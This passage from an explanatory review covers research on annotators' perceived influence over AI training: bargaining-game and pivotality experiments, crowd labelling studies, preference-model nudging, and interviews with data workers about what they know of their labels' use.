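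The control group's choices aren't necessarily the correct ones. A responder offered $2 could ask herself "Will I take this?" or "Should an AI offer people this?" She could sincerely answer yes to the first and no to the second, but the game only lets her accept or reject the offer. The control group had no reason to consider the second question. Their choices are better data for predicting which offers people accept, but the trainers' choices may be better for building an AI that makes offers people think are right.

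There is some evidence that people hold machines to a stricter standard than humans. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in the UK and the US how socially appropriate different choices in bargaining games were. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which gave them a reason to report what they thought others believed. Participants rated splits made by a language model on a person's behalf as less appropriate than the same splits made by a human, although the most common answer did not change. They also thought it more appropriate to reject a machine's offer than a person's. A trainer who turns down $2 to stop an AI from making such offers could be applying a standard she expects other people to share.

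The trainers' behaviour towards human partners fits this account poorly. In the 2023 experiments, people rejected offers from other participants about as often as offers from the AI. Rejecting another person's $2 offer costs that person $8. It seems odd to take that money from a stranger to train an AI, and someone who had thought carefully about the AI's future conduct might at least have hesitated.

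WashU reports that the researchers did not ask participants about their motives, and that Kool thinks the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject offers that seem unfair. He said people "may not really be thinking about the future consequences". The results were similar when nobody was going to face the AI, and also when accepting would have paid twice, which supports his explanation. Mentioning training seems to have reminded participants of fairness more than it led them to plan carefully how to improve a model.

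People can stand by a judgement they made quickly. Trainers in the first experiment turned down more of the unfair offers and left the fair ones alone, whereas careless people would have rejected offers at random. To test whether trainers would stand by their choices, an experimenter could ask people in advance what they would accept themselves and what they think an AI should offer, then see which answer their later rejections matched. If trainers rejected the offers they had said an AI should never make, the case that their choices were considered would be much stronger.

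The shop could ask both questions on its refund review form. A reviewer reading the polite refusal sent to the customer who had been in hospital would rate how well it handled her case, then say separately whether the chatbot should reply this way to everyone in her position.

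## Experiments that vary how much one person's data counts

Treiman, Ho and Kool's participants knew that they were training an AI, but not how much their choices would count. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, told everyone that an algorithm would learn from their choices, and varied how much of its training data each person supplied. They call this share of influence pivotality, and a fully pivotal person alone determines what the trained system does.

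### Thirty choices and a thirty-first

Students at Goethe University Frankfurt took part online in the summer of 2020. They first did five dull tasks, finding number sequences in blocks of zeros and ones, to earn points for the main game. The experimenters then paired them up and randomly chose one person in each pair as the decider. The decider made 30 choices between two fixed splits of points, and the partner had no say.

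In 18 of the 30 choices, one split was better for the decider and the other was better for her partner. How much the decider had to give up to help her partner varied widely. In one choice, she could take 890 points and leave 140, or take 850 and leave 520, so giving up 40 points gained her partner 380. In another, she had to give up 360 points for her partner to gain 120.

A random forest then made a 31st choice by predicting which split the people in the training data would have preferred. The prediction came from a vote among ten decision trees, each a set of simple rules learned from a random part of the data. The experimenters paid each pair one euro per 100 points for the algorithm's choice and for one of the decider's 30 choices, picked at random. Participants earned €14.25 on average, about half of which depended on what the algorithm had learned.

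The instructions stated how much weight the algorithm would give the decider's data: 100%, 50% or 1%. Nobody could start until they had correctly answered questions about whose choices would train it. The working paper reports these results for the 18 choices in which interests conflicted:

| Whose choices trained the AI | Deciders | Selfish choices | p-value, compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|---|
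| The decider's alone | 34 | 66.0% | |
| The decider's and one other person's | 34 | 80.1% | 0.010 |
| The decider's and 99 other people's | 29 | 80.3% | 0.019 |
| The decider's alone, but the AI chose for another pair | 30 | 68.5% | 0.693 |

Deciders who supplied 1% of the data chose selfishly about 14 percentage points more often than those who supplied all of it. The groups were small, so the true difference could plausibly be from about 3 to 26 points.

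Klockmann and colleagues also estimated how much weight deciders put on their partner's payoff. If the weight is w, a decider values a split at:

(1 − w) × her own points + w × her partner's points

When deciders were ahead of their partners, the weight w was 0.39 for those who trained the AI alone and 0.25 for those who supplied 1% of the data. A person with the higher weight would give up a point if her partner gained more than about 1.5 points, while a person with the lower weight would do so only if her partner gained more than about 3.

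### Responsibility or money

A decider whose choices alone train the AI can profit from a selfish choice both directly and by teaching the AI to favour her. Someone who supplies 1% of the data gets almost none of the second benefit, and Klockmann and colleagues thought she might take more for herself in the first 30 choices to compensate.

Her partner's losses shrink by the same proportion, though. Giving up 40 points so that a partner gains 380 is the same trade-off whether the choice counts once or twice. A decider who weighed only the two payoffs should therefore have behaved the same way regardless of how much of the data she supplied.

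The experimenters tested the money explanation with the group whose AI chose for another pair. These deciders were fully responsible for what that pair received, but they couldn't affect their own 31st payment, because another person's choices trained the AI that determined it. If losing the financial benefit makes people more selfish, this group should have behaved like the deciders who supplied 1% of the data, but they behaved much more like those who trained an AI for themselves. Klockmann and colleagues, who had predicted the opposite, conclude that responsibility matters and the financial incentive does not.

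The second half of that conclusion is too strong. The gap between 66.0% and 68.5% is small, but the paper's standard errors are consistent with a true difference anywhere from about 10 points less selfishness to 15 points more. That range includes an effect as large as the one the researchers attribute to responsibility.

A more direct comparison is between the deciders who supplied 1% of the data and those who trained an AI for another pair. Neither group stood to gain or lose much money from what the AI learned from them, but only the second was responsible for the result. The groups differed by about 12 points, with a plausible range of 1 to 23. This difference narrowly supports the responsibility explanation and fits Treiman and colleagues' finding that people rejected unfair offers about as often when training an AI for strangers as when training one for themselves.

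### Sharing with one person or with 99

Sharing the training with one other person had about the same effect as sharing it with 99. If people became more selfish in proportion to their lost influence, those who supplied half the data should have fallen between the other two groups. Perhaps people respond mainly to whether anyone else is responsible, rather than to the percentage. However, a real difference of up to about 9 points between sharing with one person and sharing with 99 could have gone undetected.

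The deciders who shared with one person faced a second change. Their AI's choice paid a bonus to the earlier pair whose data it had used, so their choices affected more people. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) reach the same overall conclusion in the published version, *Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (European Economic Review), and add that such effects on outsiders do not explain the result.

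The headline difference may be somewhat too large for two other reasons. About a third of participants in the baseline group studied economics, compared with about half in the two groups that shared the training, and economics students tended to choose more selfishly. When Klockmann and colleagues adjusted for field of study, age, gender and semester, the effect of supplying 1% of the data fell from 8.9 to 6.5 points over all 30 choices and was significant only at the 10% level. They also collected data from 61 deciders who shared with one person but analysed only the 34 who took part during the same period as the other groups, which is defensible but leaves out almost half of that group's data.

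The experiment also had no group that played without training an AI, so it can't show whether sharing responsibility made people more selfish or having sole responsibility made them more generous. Klockmann and colleagues prefer the first explanation, in which people use the large pool of data as an excuse. But they also note that deciders with sole responsibility put some positive weight on their partner's payoff even when the partner was already ahead, which is unusual in such games. Most annotators share their influence with many others, so ordinary annotation has a problem if sharing makes people careless of others' interests. If instead sole responsibility makes people unusually considerate, ordinary annotation may be fine, and developers could get more considerate labels by making one person responsible for an item.

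### What deciders expected of other people

Expecting others to be selfish doesn't explain why the people who supplied 1% of the data were more selfish themselves. After the 30 choices, Klockmann and colleagues asked everyone whose payment depended on other people's data to predict what an AI trained only on those people's data would choose, and paid them for correct answers. Average predictions did not differ significantly between groups.

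People who expected others to be selfish tended to be more selfish themselves. Among deciders training an AI for another pair, each additional selfish prediction, out of three, was associated with 13.5 points more selfish choices. The figure was 7.6 points for those who shared the training with one person, and 5.3, not significantly different from zero, for those who shared it with 99. The researchers suggest that people who are responsible for others use other people's selfishness to justify their own, and that people whose data has little influence don't need a justification.

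The evidence for this idea is limited. The difference between 13.5 and 5.3 is not statistically significant by the paper's standard errors. The deciders also made their predictions after choosing and may have assumed that other people were like them.

### When the AI will affect people later

In their companion study, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann and colleagues used the same 30 choices but varied who would be affected by the results. The baseline group was the same 34 people who trained an AI alone in the pivotality study, so the two studies are not independent.

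One group learned that their choices would also help train an AI for a pair of future participants. They chose selfishly in 68.3% of the conflicting choices, compared with 66.0% in the baseline group. In another group, the decider and her partner would later receive bonuses equal to half of what the AI gave the future decider and the future partner, respectively. This group chose selfishly 73.0% of the time. The difference between 66.0% and 68.3% was not statistically significant, nor was the difference between 68.3% and 73.0%.

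The experimenters then added a 50% chance that the two bonuses would be swapped, in which case the decider would get the one based on the future partner's payoff. An AI that had learned to shortchange partners could now cost her money, and the selfish share fell to 48.4%. In the journal version, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) conclude that people who know the AI they train will affect a future generation behave more generously only when they risk being harmed themselves.

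Self-interest explains part of this. Under the swap, someone who cared only about money would have become generous in three of the 18 conflicting choices, those in which giving up 40 points gained the partner 380, and this would lower the selfish share by 17 percentage points. The actual fall was 25 percentage points, give or take 9, so the choices alone don't rule out a purely financial explanation. The estimated weights are stronger evidence against it. When the decider was behind her partner, the weight on the partner's payoff rose by 0.29, and the financial change would account for only 0.10 of that.

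Another group faced a swap in their own 31st payment, with no future pair involved, and chose selfishly 58.2% of the time. The deciders whose choices also affected a future pair were more generous, even though they had less of their own money at risk. That suggests some concern for the future pair, but the result weakened after Klockmann and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons they made.

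The risk of a swapped bonus also slowed deciders down. They took 13.9 seconds per choice, 41% longer than the 9.9 seconds taken by those with the same bonus but no swap. Decision time is the closest thing to a measure of care in either study, but this result came from an exploratory analysis, and the swap also made the payment more complicated to think about. Telling deciders only that their data would affect a future pair did not significantly change their speed.

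Taken at face value, these findings suggest that reminding an annotator how many people will use a chatbot may do little to improve her labels. Using it herself or, like the refund reviewer, dealing with the customers it misleads may matter more. Neither study tested this on annotators.

### From generosity to accuracy

People seem to do less for others when someone else shares the responsibility, and this part of the result plausibly carries over to annotation. It doesn't depend on an AI being involved. In *Pivotal or Popular*, Gee, Kiyawat and colleagues ran a laboratory experiment in which donations had to reach a threshold to trigger a matching gift. People whose own donation would decide whether the group reached the threshold were more than twice as likely to give.

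But these experiments measure generosity. In a dictator game, as economists call this kind of one-sided choice, neither split is wrong, so a decider who keeps 890 points hasn't made a mistake. An annotator's selfish choice would probably be to save herself some work. She earns nothing extra by approving a reply that offers refunds for 60 days, but she saves 24 seconds if she doesn't open the policy page. People who share responsibility might skip that check more often, but that is a conjecture. That their labels would be worse as a result is a further conjecture, since some would remember the policy correctly anyway.

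The effect could be stronger in annotation than in the game. In the game, adding other people's data reduced both what the decider could gain through the AI from a selfish choice and what her partner could lose. In annotation, checking the policy takes just as long when the label has less influence, so annotators already have a reason to skip the check, and feeling that others are responsible would add to it.

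The effect could also be weaker among annotators. Nobody checked whether the deciders were generous, and they lost no work by being selfish. An annotator may fail a gold question or lose her place on a project, and one who takes pride in her expertise may want to be right whether or not the label counts.

The students also knew more about their influence than annotators usually do. An annotator working alone on one reply at a time may never think of the thousands of others doing the same job, and so not see the responsibility as shared. An annotator who does think of them probably already believes that she supplies much less than 1% of the data. If most of the effect appears as soon as a second person is involved, telling her that she is one of 10,000 annotators instead of one of 1,000 should make little difference.

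An expert who writes the only rubric for a type of question is more like the deciders whose choices alone trained an AI. A developer could truthfully tell her that nobody else's criteria will be used. For ordinary annotators, Klockmann and colleagues recommend that companies give employees a more general reminder that ethics matters in every decision, even when many people's data train the algorithm. They did not test whether such reminders work.

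Their result shows why a developer should care about people who each have little influence. Suppose 100 people each decide that their own choices hardly count, and each becomes as selfish as the deciders who supplied 1% of the data. Each is right about her own influence, but together they raise the share of selfish choices in the training data from 66% to 80%. The equivalent in annotation might be 100 reviewers who approve whatever the chatbot wrote because approving is quickest. More labels wouldn't remove this error, because the reviewers share it.

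An experiment on accuracy could keep most of this design. Annotators would check the same refund replies for the same pay, but the experimenters would truthfully tell half of them that theirs is the only review and the other half that theirs is one of a hundred. They could then count each group's wrong labels and how often each group opened the policy page.

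## Experiments on labelling tasks: purpose, wording and wasted work

Researchers have also run experiments on labelling tasks, where some answers are usually better than others. Most of these experiments changed the question, the screen or the pay, but two changed what people believed would happen to their labels. In one, crowd workers learned that the labels would be thrown away, and in the other, students learned that the program they were judging was only a recording.

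### Labels that nobody will keep

For *Breaking Monotony with Meaning* (2012), Chandler and Kapelner hired 2,471 people from the US and India through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site where people do short tasks for small payments. Workers had to find the cells in a medical image and click as close as possible to the centre of each one. Every image contained the same 90 cells in a different arrangement and took about five minutes. Workers earned 10 cents for the first image, 9 cents for the second, and so on down to 2 cents. They could stop whenever they liked and didn't know they were in an experiment.

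Chandler and Kapelner randomly divided the workers into three groups. The first watched a video that thanked them and explained that their labels would help researchers identify tumour cells. The second watched the same instructions with "objects of interest" in place of "tumour cells" and no mention of the purpose. The third watched the second group's video but also saw a warning that nobody would record their labels, which they had to acknowledge in a quiz. After each image, workers in this group saw a reminder that their points would not be saved but they would still be paid.

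| What the workers learned about their labels | Labelled at least one image | Labelled five or more | Cells marked within two pixels of the centre | Average hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They help researchers find tumour cells | 80.6% | 45.6% | 67.6% | $1.34 |
| Nothing | 76.2% | 37.1% | 65.1% | $1.41 |
| Nobody will keep them | 72.3% | 34.3% | 61.4% | $1.49 |

Workers given the tumour explanation were about 4 percentage points more likely to finish an image than workers told nothing about the purpose, and 8.5 points more likely to finish at least five. They also earned slightly less per hour, because later images paid less. The warning about discarded labels seems to have discouraged some people from taking part, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). The warning had no detectable effect on how many people labelled five or more images.

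Accuracy showed the opposite pattern. Workers who thought they were helping cancer researchers were not detectably more accurate than those who were told nothing, while workers who expected their labels to be discarded were less accurate. The share of cells the discarded group marked precisely was 3.7 percentage points lower if each worker counts equally, and 7.2 points lower if each image counts equally, as in Chandler and Kapelner's main analysis. The second figure gives more weight to people who labelled many images, so the warning probably reduced accuracy more among them.

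The discarded group kept trying, and got within five pixels of the centre for 88% of cells, compared with 90% for the group that was told nothing. Most people in the discarded group seem to have worked at about the same pace but less precisely.

This is the closest test of what happens when annotators believe that nobody will use their labels, but the warning probably also led them to expect that nobody would check their work. In the earlier calculation about whether the refund reviewer should open the policy page, the warning would reduce both her perceived influence and the pay she stands to lose. Chandler and Kapelner's own explanation for the result is that workers have no incentive to be careful if they know nobody will check. The quiz warned every group that the employer could reject inaccurate work, but the group told its labels would be discarded was also repeatedly promised payment.

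A survey at the end gives some support to the explanation about checking. On a five-point scale, workers in the discarded group rated the task's meaningfulness at 3.44, compared with 3.54 for those who were told nothing and 4.37 for the tumour group. The difference between the discarded group and those told nothing was not significant, so the warning made people less accurate without clearly making the work feel more pointless. But only people who stayed to the end answered the survey, and the most discouraged may already have left.

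An experimenter could separate the two explanations by promising every worker the same checks, perhaps with gold questions, and telling half of them that their labels would be deleted afterwards. If those workers were still less accurate, the cause would more clearly be their belief that their labels had no influence.

The tumour explanation doesn't cleanly test perceived influence either, because it came with thanks, a worthy cause, 16 mentions of tumours or cells before the first image and a photograph of a researcher. An annotator for the headphone shop could be certain that her labels will train the chatbot without feeling appreciated or part of a worthy cause. The workers' belief that their labels had influence was also false, since Chandler and Kapelner had assembled the images in Photoshop and already knew where every cell was.

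Other experiments support the idea that purpose matters to people doing small tasks. Chandler and Kapelner adapted their experiment from a laboratory study by Ariely, Kamenica and Prelec, in which students assembled Lego or searched sheets of random letters, and they report similar results where the two are comparable. Rogstadius, Kostakos and colleagues found in *An Assessment of Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation on Task Performance* that crowd workers were more accurate when they had more reason to care about the task itself, so a good purpose may sometimes improve accuracy as well as output. Chandler and Kapelner added accuracy as a measure to the earlier design, so the drop in accuracy among workers whose labels were to be discarded still needs its own replication.

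Annotators rarely get such a blunt warning. An Airbnb agent who knew that a filter removed a third of the examples for the reply-writing model would still expect most of her labels to be kept. Chandler and Kapelner tested only the extreme case, where people expect to lose all their labels, so their results can't show whether accuracy falls gradually as the expected loss grows or only when it is total.

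### Asking for a fact or a verdict

Suppose the shop has a rule against curt replies. It could ask reviewers whether a reply is curt, or whether it breaks the rule. Logically, the two questions should get the same answer.

Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people often label an item differently when asked about its features than when asked whether it breaks a rule. They wrote four sets of rules, covering clothes in an office or school, school meals, dogs in an apartment building and comments in an online forum. Each set prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. People on Mechanical Turk then judged 2,000 photographs or comments for each set. Some said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. Others saw the rule, said whether the item broke it and then selected the features that justified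 their answer. Twenty people judged every item in each way.

For the first group, Balagopalan and colleagues counted an item as a violation if the labeller had said yes to any of the three features. This produced more violations than asking about the rule directly in all four settings. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothes and comments, and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. For a typical dog, three or four more people out of 20 gave answers that amounted to banning it when they were asked about its features.

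Answers to the two questions differed significantly for 38% of all meals and for 63% of the meals whose features people disagreed about. They differed significantly for only 3.5% of the comments.

Some of the gap may come from asking three questions instead of one. A labeller who mistakenly says yes 5% of the time has a 14% chance of doing so at least once in three questions, compared with 5% on a single question about the rule. That could produce a gap of up to nine points, enough to explain the results for clothes and comments but not for meals and dogs. People who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often, although someone who has just said that a meal is allowed may be reluctant to tick a box saying it has too much sugar.

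Balagopalan and colleagues also tested whether people judging features lacked context, since a skirt that seems short in an office might not seem short at a party. They told another group how the judgements would be used, for instance to decide whether clothes could be worn in an office or school. This group's answers still differed from those of people who judged whether the rule was broken, so describing the setting was not enough to make people answer a factual question as though they were deciding a case.

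The researchers then trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested how well they predicted people's verdicts about the rules. The models trained on factual labels were less accurate and found violations where people had not. On average, using factual labels did as much harm as randomly corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels, or discarding 50% to 95% of the data. For forum comments, switching a small language model from factual labels to verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while replacing it with a larger model that still used factual labels improved accuracy by only 2.1%. However, results for comments varied a lot between training runs.

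If the shop trained an automatic checker on answers to "is this reply curt?" and used it to enforce the rule, the checker would probably flag replies that the same reviewers would have let through.

Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people weigh mistakes differently in the two tasks, because wrongly deciding that a dog breaks the rules could harm its owner, while wrongly calling it large only misdescribes it. If this is right, labellers were thinking about the consequences of their answers even though the rules were fictional. But the experiment did not vary those consequences or what people believed about training, so it shows that the question asked affects the labels and only hints that perceived influence does too.

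The effect ran in the opposite direction from the one in the bargaining games, which is a reason not to generalise from them. Treiman, Ho and Kool's participants became stricter about low offers when they thought they were training an AI, whereas these labellers were more lenient when they had to give a verdict. Thinking about consequences may make people stricter or more lenient, depending on who they think their answer will affect.

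### How much room the instructions leave

Annotators also have to decide whose standard to use when a question is open to interpretation. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) that developers should choose between two approaches before collecting labels. In the descriptive approach, annotators give their own views, and disagreement is useful information about what people believe. In the prescriptive approach, annotators apply a single view set out in written guidelines, and disagreement means somebody has made a mistake or the guidelines are unclear. A researcher studying opinions about hate speech would want the first, and a social media company enforcing its content policy would want the second.

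This overlaps with the three roles for annotators in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, but Röttger and colleagues also ran an experiment. They asked 60 annotators, in three groups of 20, to label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| What the annotators had | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| A question about whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 73.9% | 0.20 |
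| A question about whether it met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| The same question about criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Fleiss' kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, with 0 meaning none and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Asking people to apply criteria made no difference to agreement when they had only a short definition. They tended to disagree about the same posts as the people giving personal opinions. Detailed guidelines made a large difference. People seem to rely on their own views when the instructions don't settle a case, whatever the question asks for.

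High agreement doesn't prove that labels are right, since 20 people can faithfully apply a bad policy. But the experiment does suggest that an annotator's beliefs about training could matter more for the customer who was in hospital, whom the shop's policy may not mention, than for the 60-day limit, which the policy settles. This is a guess, because Röttger and colleagues didn't tell any group how a developer would use its labels.

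Smaller changes to a task also affect the labels. Slides from a short course at AAPOR (2026), a professional association for survey researchers, describe an experiment with five designs for labelling offensive language and hate speech. The share of posts that annotators called offensive ranged from 52% to 59% across the designs, and the share they called hate speech from 27% to 34%. For offensive language, the balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on each category) of models trained on these labels ranged from 77% to 80%. Researchers studying perceived influence therefore have to keep the screen and the question identical for every group, or they could mistake an effect of the layout for an effect of the belief.

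### What a comparison is supposed to compare

An annotator may know that a model will learn from her choices and still misunderstand what it will learn. Suppose she compares two conversations. In one, the chatbot correctly guesses when a customer bought some headphones and gives the right answer. In the other, it asks for the date, and the customer gives up before replying. The first conversation had the better outcome, but the chatbot made the better decision in the second. The developer's training method might assume that the annotator is choosing by outcome when she is choosing by the quality of the decision.

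Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether they could change the standard people used to compare options. Participants learned a simple computer game in which a delivery vehicle lost a point for each move, gained a point for each coin and gained 50 for reaching its destination. They then compared pairs of short routes. One training method assumes that people prefer the route with more points, while another assumes that they prefer the route with less regret, meaning the one whose moves were closer to the best available. These assumptions can favour different routes, for example when one route picks up a coin by driving away from the destination.

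In the first experiment, the screen showed either the points or the regret for each route, and a control group saw neither number. Each group had about 40 people. Nobody told participants to use the numbers, but the choices of those who saw one moved significantly towards the routes that number favoured. A real developer couldn't display these numbers, because calculating them requires knowing in advance what people value.

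The team then tried two methods that a developer could use. One was teaching people to calculate one of the quantities, which changed their choices in the same game. In a new game with a spaceship, people who had learned to count points still did so, but those who had learned to calculate regret chose no differently from the control group. The regret group also reported more trouble concentrating, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the lesson had tired them out.

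The simplest method was to change the question. The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while others answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The question about outcomes produced a small but significant shift towards points. The question about decision-making produced a smaller, non-significant shift towards regret. In a version of the game with random events, a question designed to make people think about expected outcomes significantly shifted them towards regret, which the researchers had not intended.

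These later experiments had only nine or ten people in each group, and each person compared about 50 pairs. The significance tests compare individual choices, but one person's choices are likely to resemble one another, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are.

Labels that fitted the training method better usually led to better models. With the same number of comparisons, the learned reward more often produced nearly perfect play. However, while people who learned to choose by points did so more consistently, models trained on their choices did worse than those trained on the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the points method, which can't always recover the right reward even from choices that follow it.

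These experiments changed what people took into account when comparing two routes. None of them varied how much people thought their choices would affect a model. Developers could use the same approach to correct a reviewer's mistaken ideas about what a chatbot will learn, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues did not test that.

### Teaching a program or criticising a recording

Knox, Glass and colleagues, in *How humans teach agents*, varied whether people thought a program was learning from them. Students at the University of Texas at Austin watched a program play Tetris. After each block landed, they could press one key to reward the move or another to punish it, and repeated presses made the feedback stronger. The program predicted the feedback each possible move would get and chose the move with the highest prediction.

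Of the 57 students in the analysis, 27 knew that the program was learning from their feedback. The other 30 thought they were criticising a recording of a program that had learned earlier. In fact, the program learned from both groups in the same way, so the feedback had the same actual influence whatever the students believed. The researchers could also measure how these beliefs affected a trained system, which neither Treiman and colleagues nor Chandler and Kapelner did.

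Students who knew they were teaching gave feedback about as often as the other group, and the programs the two groups trained cleared similar numbers of lines in 20 test games. Knox and colleagues had disagreed about what would happen, and the results supported neither prediction. Most had expected students who knew they were teaching to stop giving feedback once the program played reasonably well, which might leave it worse trained. Another idea was that these students would pay more attention and train it better.

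The researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses explain the data. The results favoured no difference by 4.67 to 1 for how often students gave feedback and by 4.28 to 1 for how well the program played. However, the alternative hypothesis covered a range of effects, half of them larger than one standard deviation, so the results are good evidence against a large effect but weaker evidence against a modest one. Groups of this size would usually be too small to reveal a difference of 0.36 standard deviations, as in Treiman and colleagues' first experiment.

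Belief might matter less in this experiment than in others for several reasons. The instructions told students to press a key whenever the program made a good or bad move, and they did so very often, so more motivation probably could not have increased their feedback much. In a second experiment, Knox and colleagues instead told people to give feedback when it felt necessary, and people gave less of it. Tetris also has a clear objective, so the students had no reason to steer the program towards values that others might reject. The researchers also point out that the program may have been able to learn well from somewhat different feedback.

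The students with the supposed recording could also assume that somebody wanted their criticism, whereas Chandler and Kapelner's "discarded" group knew that nobody would keep their work. People may care whether anyone will use their labels, but not whether they are used for training or evaluation. If so, an annotator who moved from a training project to an evaluation-only one might work just as carefully, as long as she believed that somebody would read the results.

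In the second experiment, the program started choosing moves it predicted people would dislike when its teacher gave feedback less often. Among the students who trained their programs successfully, this seemed to increase feedback, though the difference from an ordinary program was only marginally significant. Across all the students, the programs that did this ended up playing worse than the ordinary ones, so making people feel needed may get a developer more labels without improving its model.

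### When a correction takes extra work

Many annotators now start from an answer that an AI has suggested. This makes the work quicker, but it also makes accepting a suggestion easier than fixing it, which can take much longer than a click.

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Bias in the Loop* with 2,784 Prolific workers. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and said whether the figure was correct. The researchers had written the figures themselves to control the errors. Half of the annotators only had to mark wrong figures as incorrect. The others also had to find the right figure in the table and type it in.

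The people who had to type the correct figure marked fewer suggestions as wrong. They let more real errors through, as one would expect if they were avoiding work, but they also rejected fewer correct suggestions. Their raw accuracy was slightly higher overall, at 68% compared with 66%, but Beck and colleagues detected no difference after adjusting for the annotators' characteristics and the time they took.

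A form that makes corrections more laborious could make the shop's chatbot worse without reducing reviewers' overall accuracy, because some reviewing errors do more harm than others. If the shop retrains the chatbot on approved replies, a reviewer who approves the 60-day limit adds a wrong answer to the training data, while one who needlessly questions a correct reply may only waste some of a colleague's time. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group find the errors and another fix them, so that nobody can avoid work by approving a mistake.

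A week before the task, some of the annotators had also completed a separate survey about AI and automation. Those with more favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate, though sceptics rejected more correct suggestions. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent on the task. But they measured these attitudes instead of assigning them, and fewer than half of the annotators had taken the survey, so something else about sceptical people could explain their accuracy.

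Beck and colleagues tried to change people's opinion of this particular AI by making its first three suggestions either all correct or all wrong. This had no detectable effect on how people judged the remaining seven. Three examples may have been too few to change their minds, or they may have judged each table separately. Either way, whether people think an AI is reliable is a different question from whether they think their corrections will change it. A reviewer could distrust every answer a chatbot gives and still think that nobody will train on her edits.

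A bonus made little difference. Half of the annotators could earn an extra £0.75, on top of £1.95, if they were among the most accurate 10%. For someone with an average chance of winning, the bonus was worth only 7.5 pence, so a larger or more certain reward might still have an effect. The annotators may also have been doing their best already, so the result doesn't show that people ignore money.

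Whether annotators caught an error depended far more on the type of error than on anything the researchers varied. Annotators caught 82% of the figures with mistakes such as swapped digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. Most people had trouble with this last type whether or not they could win a bonus. A stronger belief in their influence would probably not have helped much either, because it would not have corrected a misunderstanding of the rules.

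## What annotators and reviewers say they know

An experimenter can tell people that their choices will train an AI or that their labels will be discarded, but annotators in ordinary jobs have to work out how their labels will be used from advertisements, instructions, managers and the tasks themselves. Several teams have interviewed or surveyed annotators and the people who commission their work, and have learned a good deal about what annotators believe but hardly anything about whether those beliefs change the labels.

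*Whose AI Dream?* (Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan, 2022) interviewed people who label data for specialist companies in India, most of them as full-time employees. AWU-CWA and TechEquity surveyed data workers in the US. Two more studies covered "requesters", the people who post labelling tasks on sites such as Mechanical Turk and Prolific. *The Problems with Proxies* (Rothschild, Wang and colleagues, 2024) asked requesters how they choose and check workers. *Locating Risk* (Qian, Shaw and colleagues, 2025) asked task designers how they warn workers about disturbing content.

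| Study | Who took part | Where | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 25 annotators, 10 industry managers and experts, 12 people whose work relies on labelled data | Annotators in India; the others in several countries | December 2020 to July 2021 |
| Rothschild and colleagues | 52 requesters, 38 doing research and 14 building commercial products | US | November 2022 to January 2023 |
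| Qian and colleagues | 23 task designers, 16 in industry and 7 in universities | 22 in the US, 1 in Portugal | Published in 2025 |
| AWU-CWA and TechEquity | 160 data workers, 15 of whom also gave interviews | US | April to July 2025 |

None of these samples is representative. Most of the Indian annotators labelled images and video for self-driving cars. AWU-CWA and TechEquity advertised their survey on social media and through workers' networks, so people with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Journalists have since interviewed professionals who train AI for companies such as Mercor, but each journalist quotes only a few of them.

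### Working for "the client"

Dzieza describes Katya (a pseudonym), who took a job with Mercor after losing her content marketing work to AI. On her first project, several hundred people wrote questions that users might ask a chatbot, ideal answers, and long lists of criteria for a good answer. Each task took hours and then went to other workers for review. Nobody told her whose model she was training or what the project was for. The project stopped two days after she started, and Mercor later cancelled it. On her next project, she graded conversations between a chatbot and real users, many of whom seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

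Some of the workers who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity knew equally little. One, who used Mechanical Turk and other sites, had labelled satellite images and still wondered, "what are those used for?" Another could not get a clear answer about what data the employer was collecting on workers' performance, or why. According to the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, people who label data on gig platforms often can't find out which company they are working for, or whether a person or an AI assesses the results.

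Annotators who know the client may still not know what it does with their labels. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google's search results for the contractor Telus, could explain Google's side-by-side tests to AWU-CWA and TechEquity, but he couldn't learn from doing them whether Google also trains on his ratings.

The Indian annotators knew from the start that their work had something to do with AI. One remembered an interviewer asking which self-driving cars he liked. But their training mostly covered the labelling software and the steps of each task, with little about AI or how a model would depend on their labels.

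Annotators don't necessarily become careless when they don't know what their work is for. Katya enjoyed her first project, which she said felt like having a real job. When the second one started at short notice on a Sunday evening, she worked until she couldn't stay awake, because she had just seen a project disappear. She was motivated more by needing money than by any belief about the model. Her grades may still have been less accurate by the end of the night.

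Knowing what the labels are for can also give an annotator a reason to do less. A client rejected one Indian annotator's work because he hadn't separated dry grass from gravel at the roadside, a distinction missing from the original guidelines. He argued that the distinction sometimes didn't matter, because a self-driving car keeps at least 30 cm from any object it detects and so would never reach grass behind a fence. His objection changed nothing, and others attributed it to laziness.

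The annotator may have been right about the car, but the client could have had another use for the distinction, which nobody had explained to him. If he had acted on his view of what the model needed, his labels would have been less detailed. The only measurement in this story is the client's rejection, which can't show whether the extra detail improved the model.

### Why employers say so little

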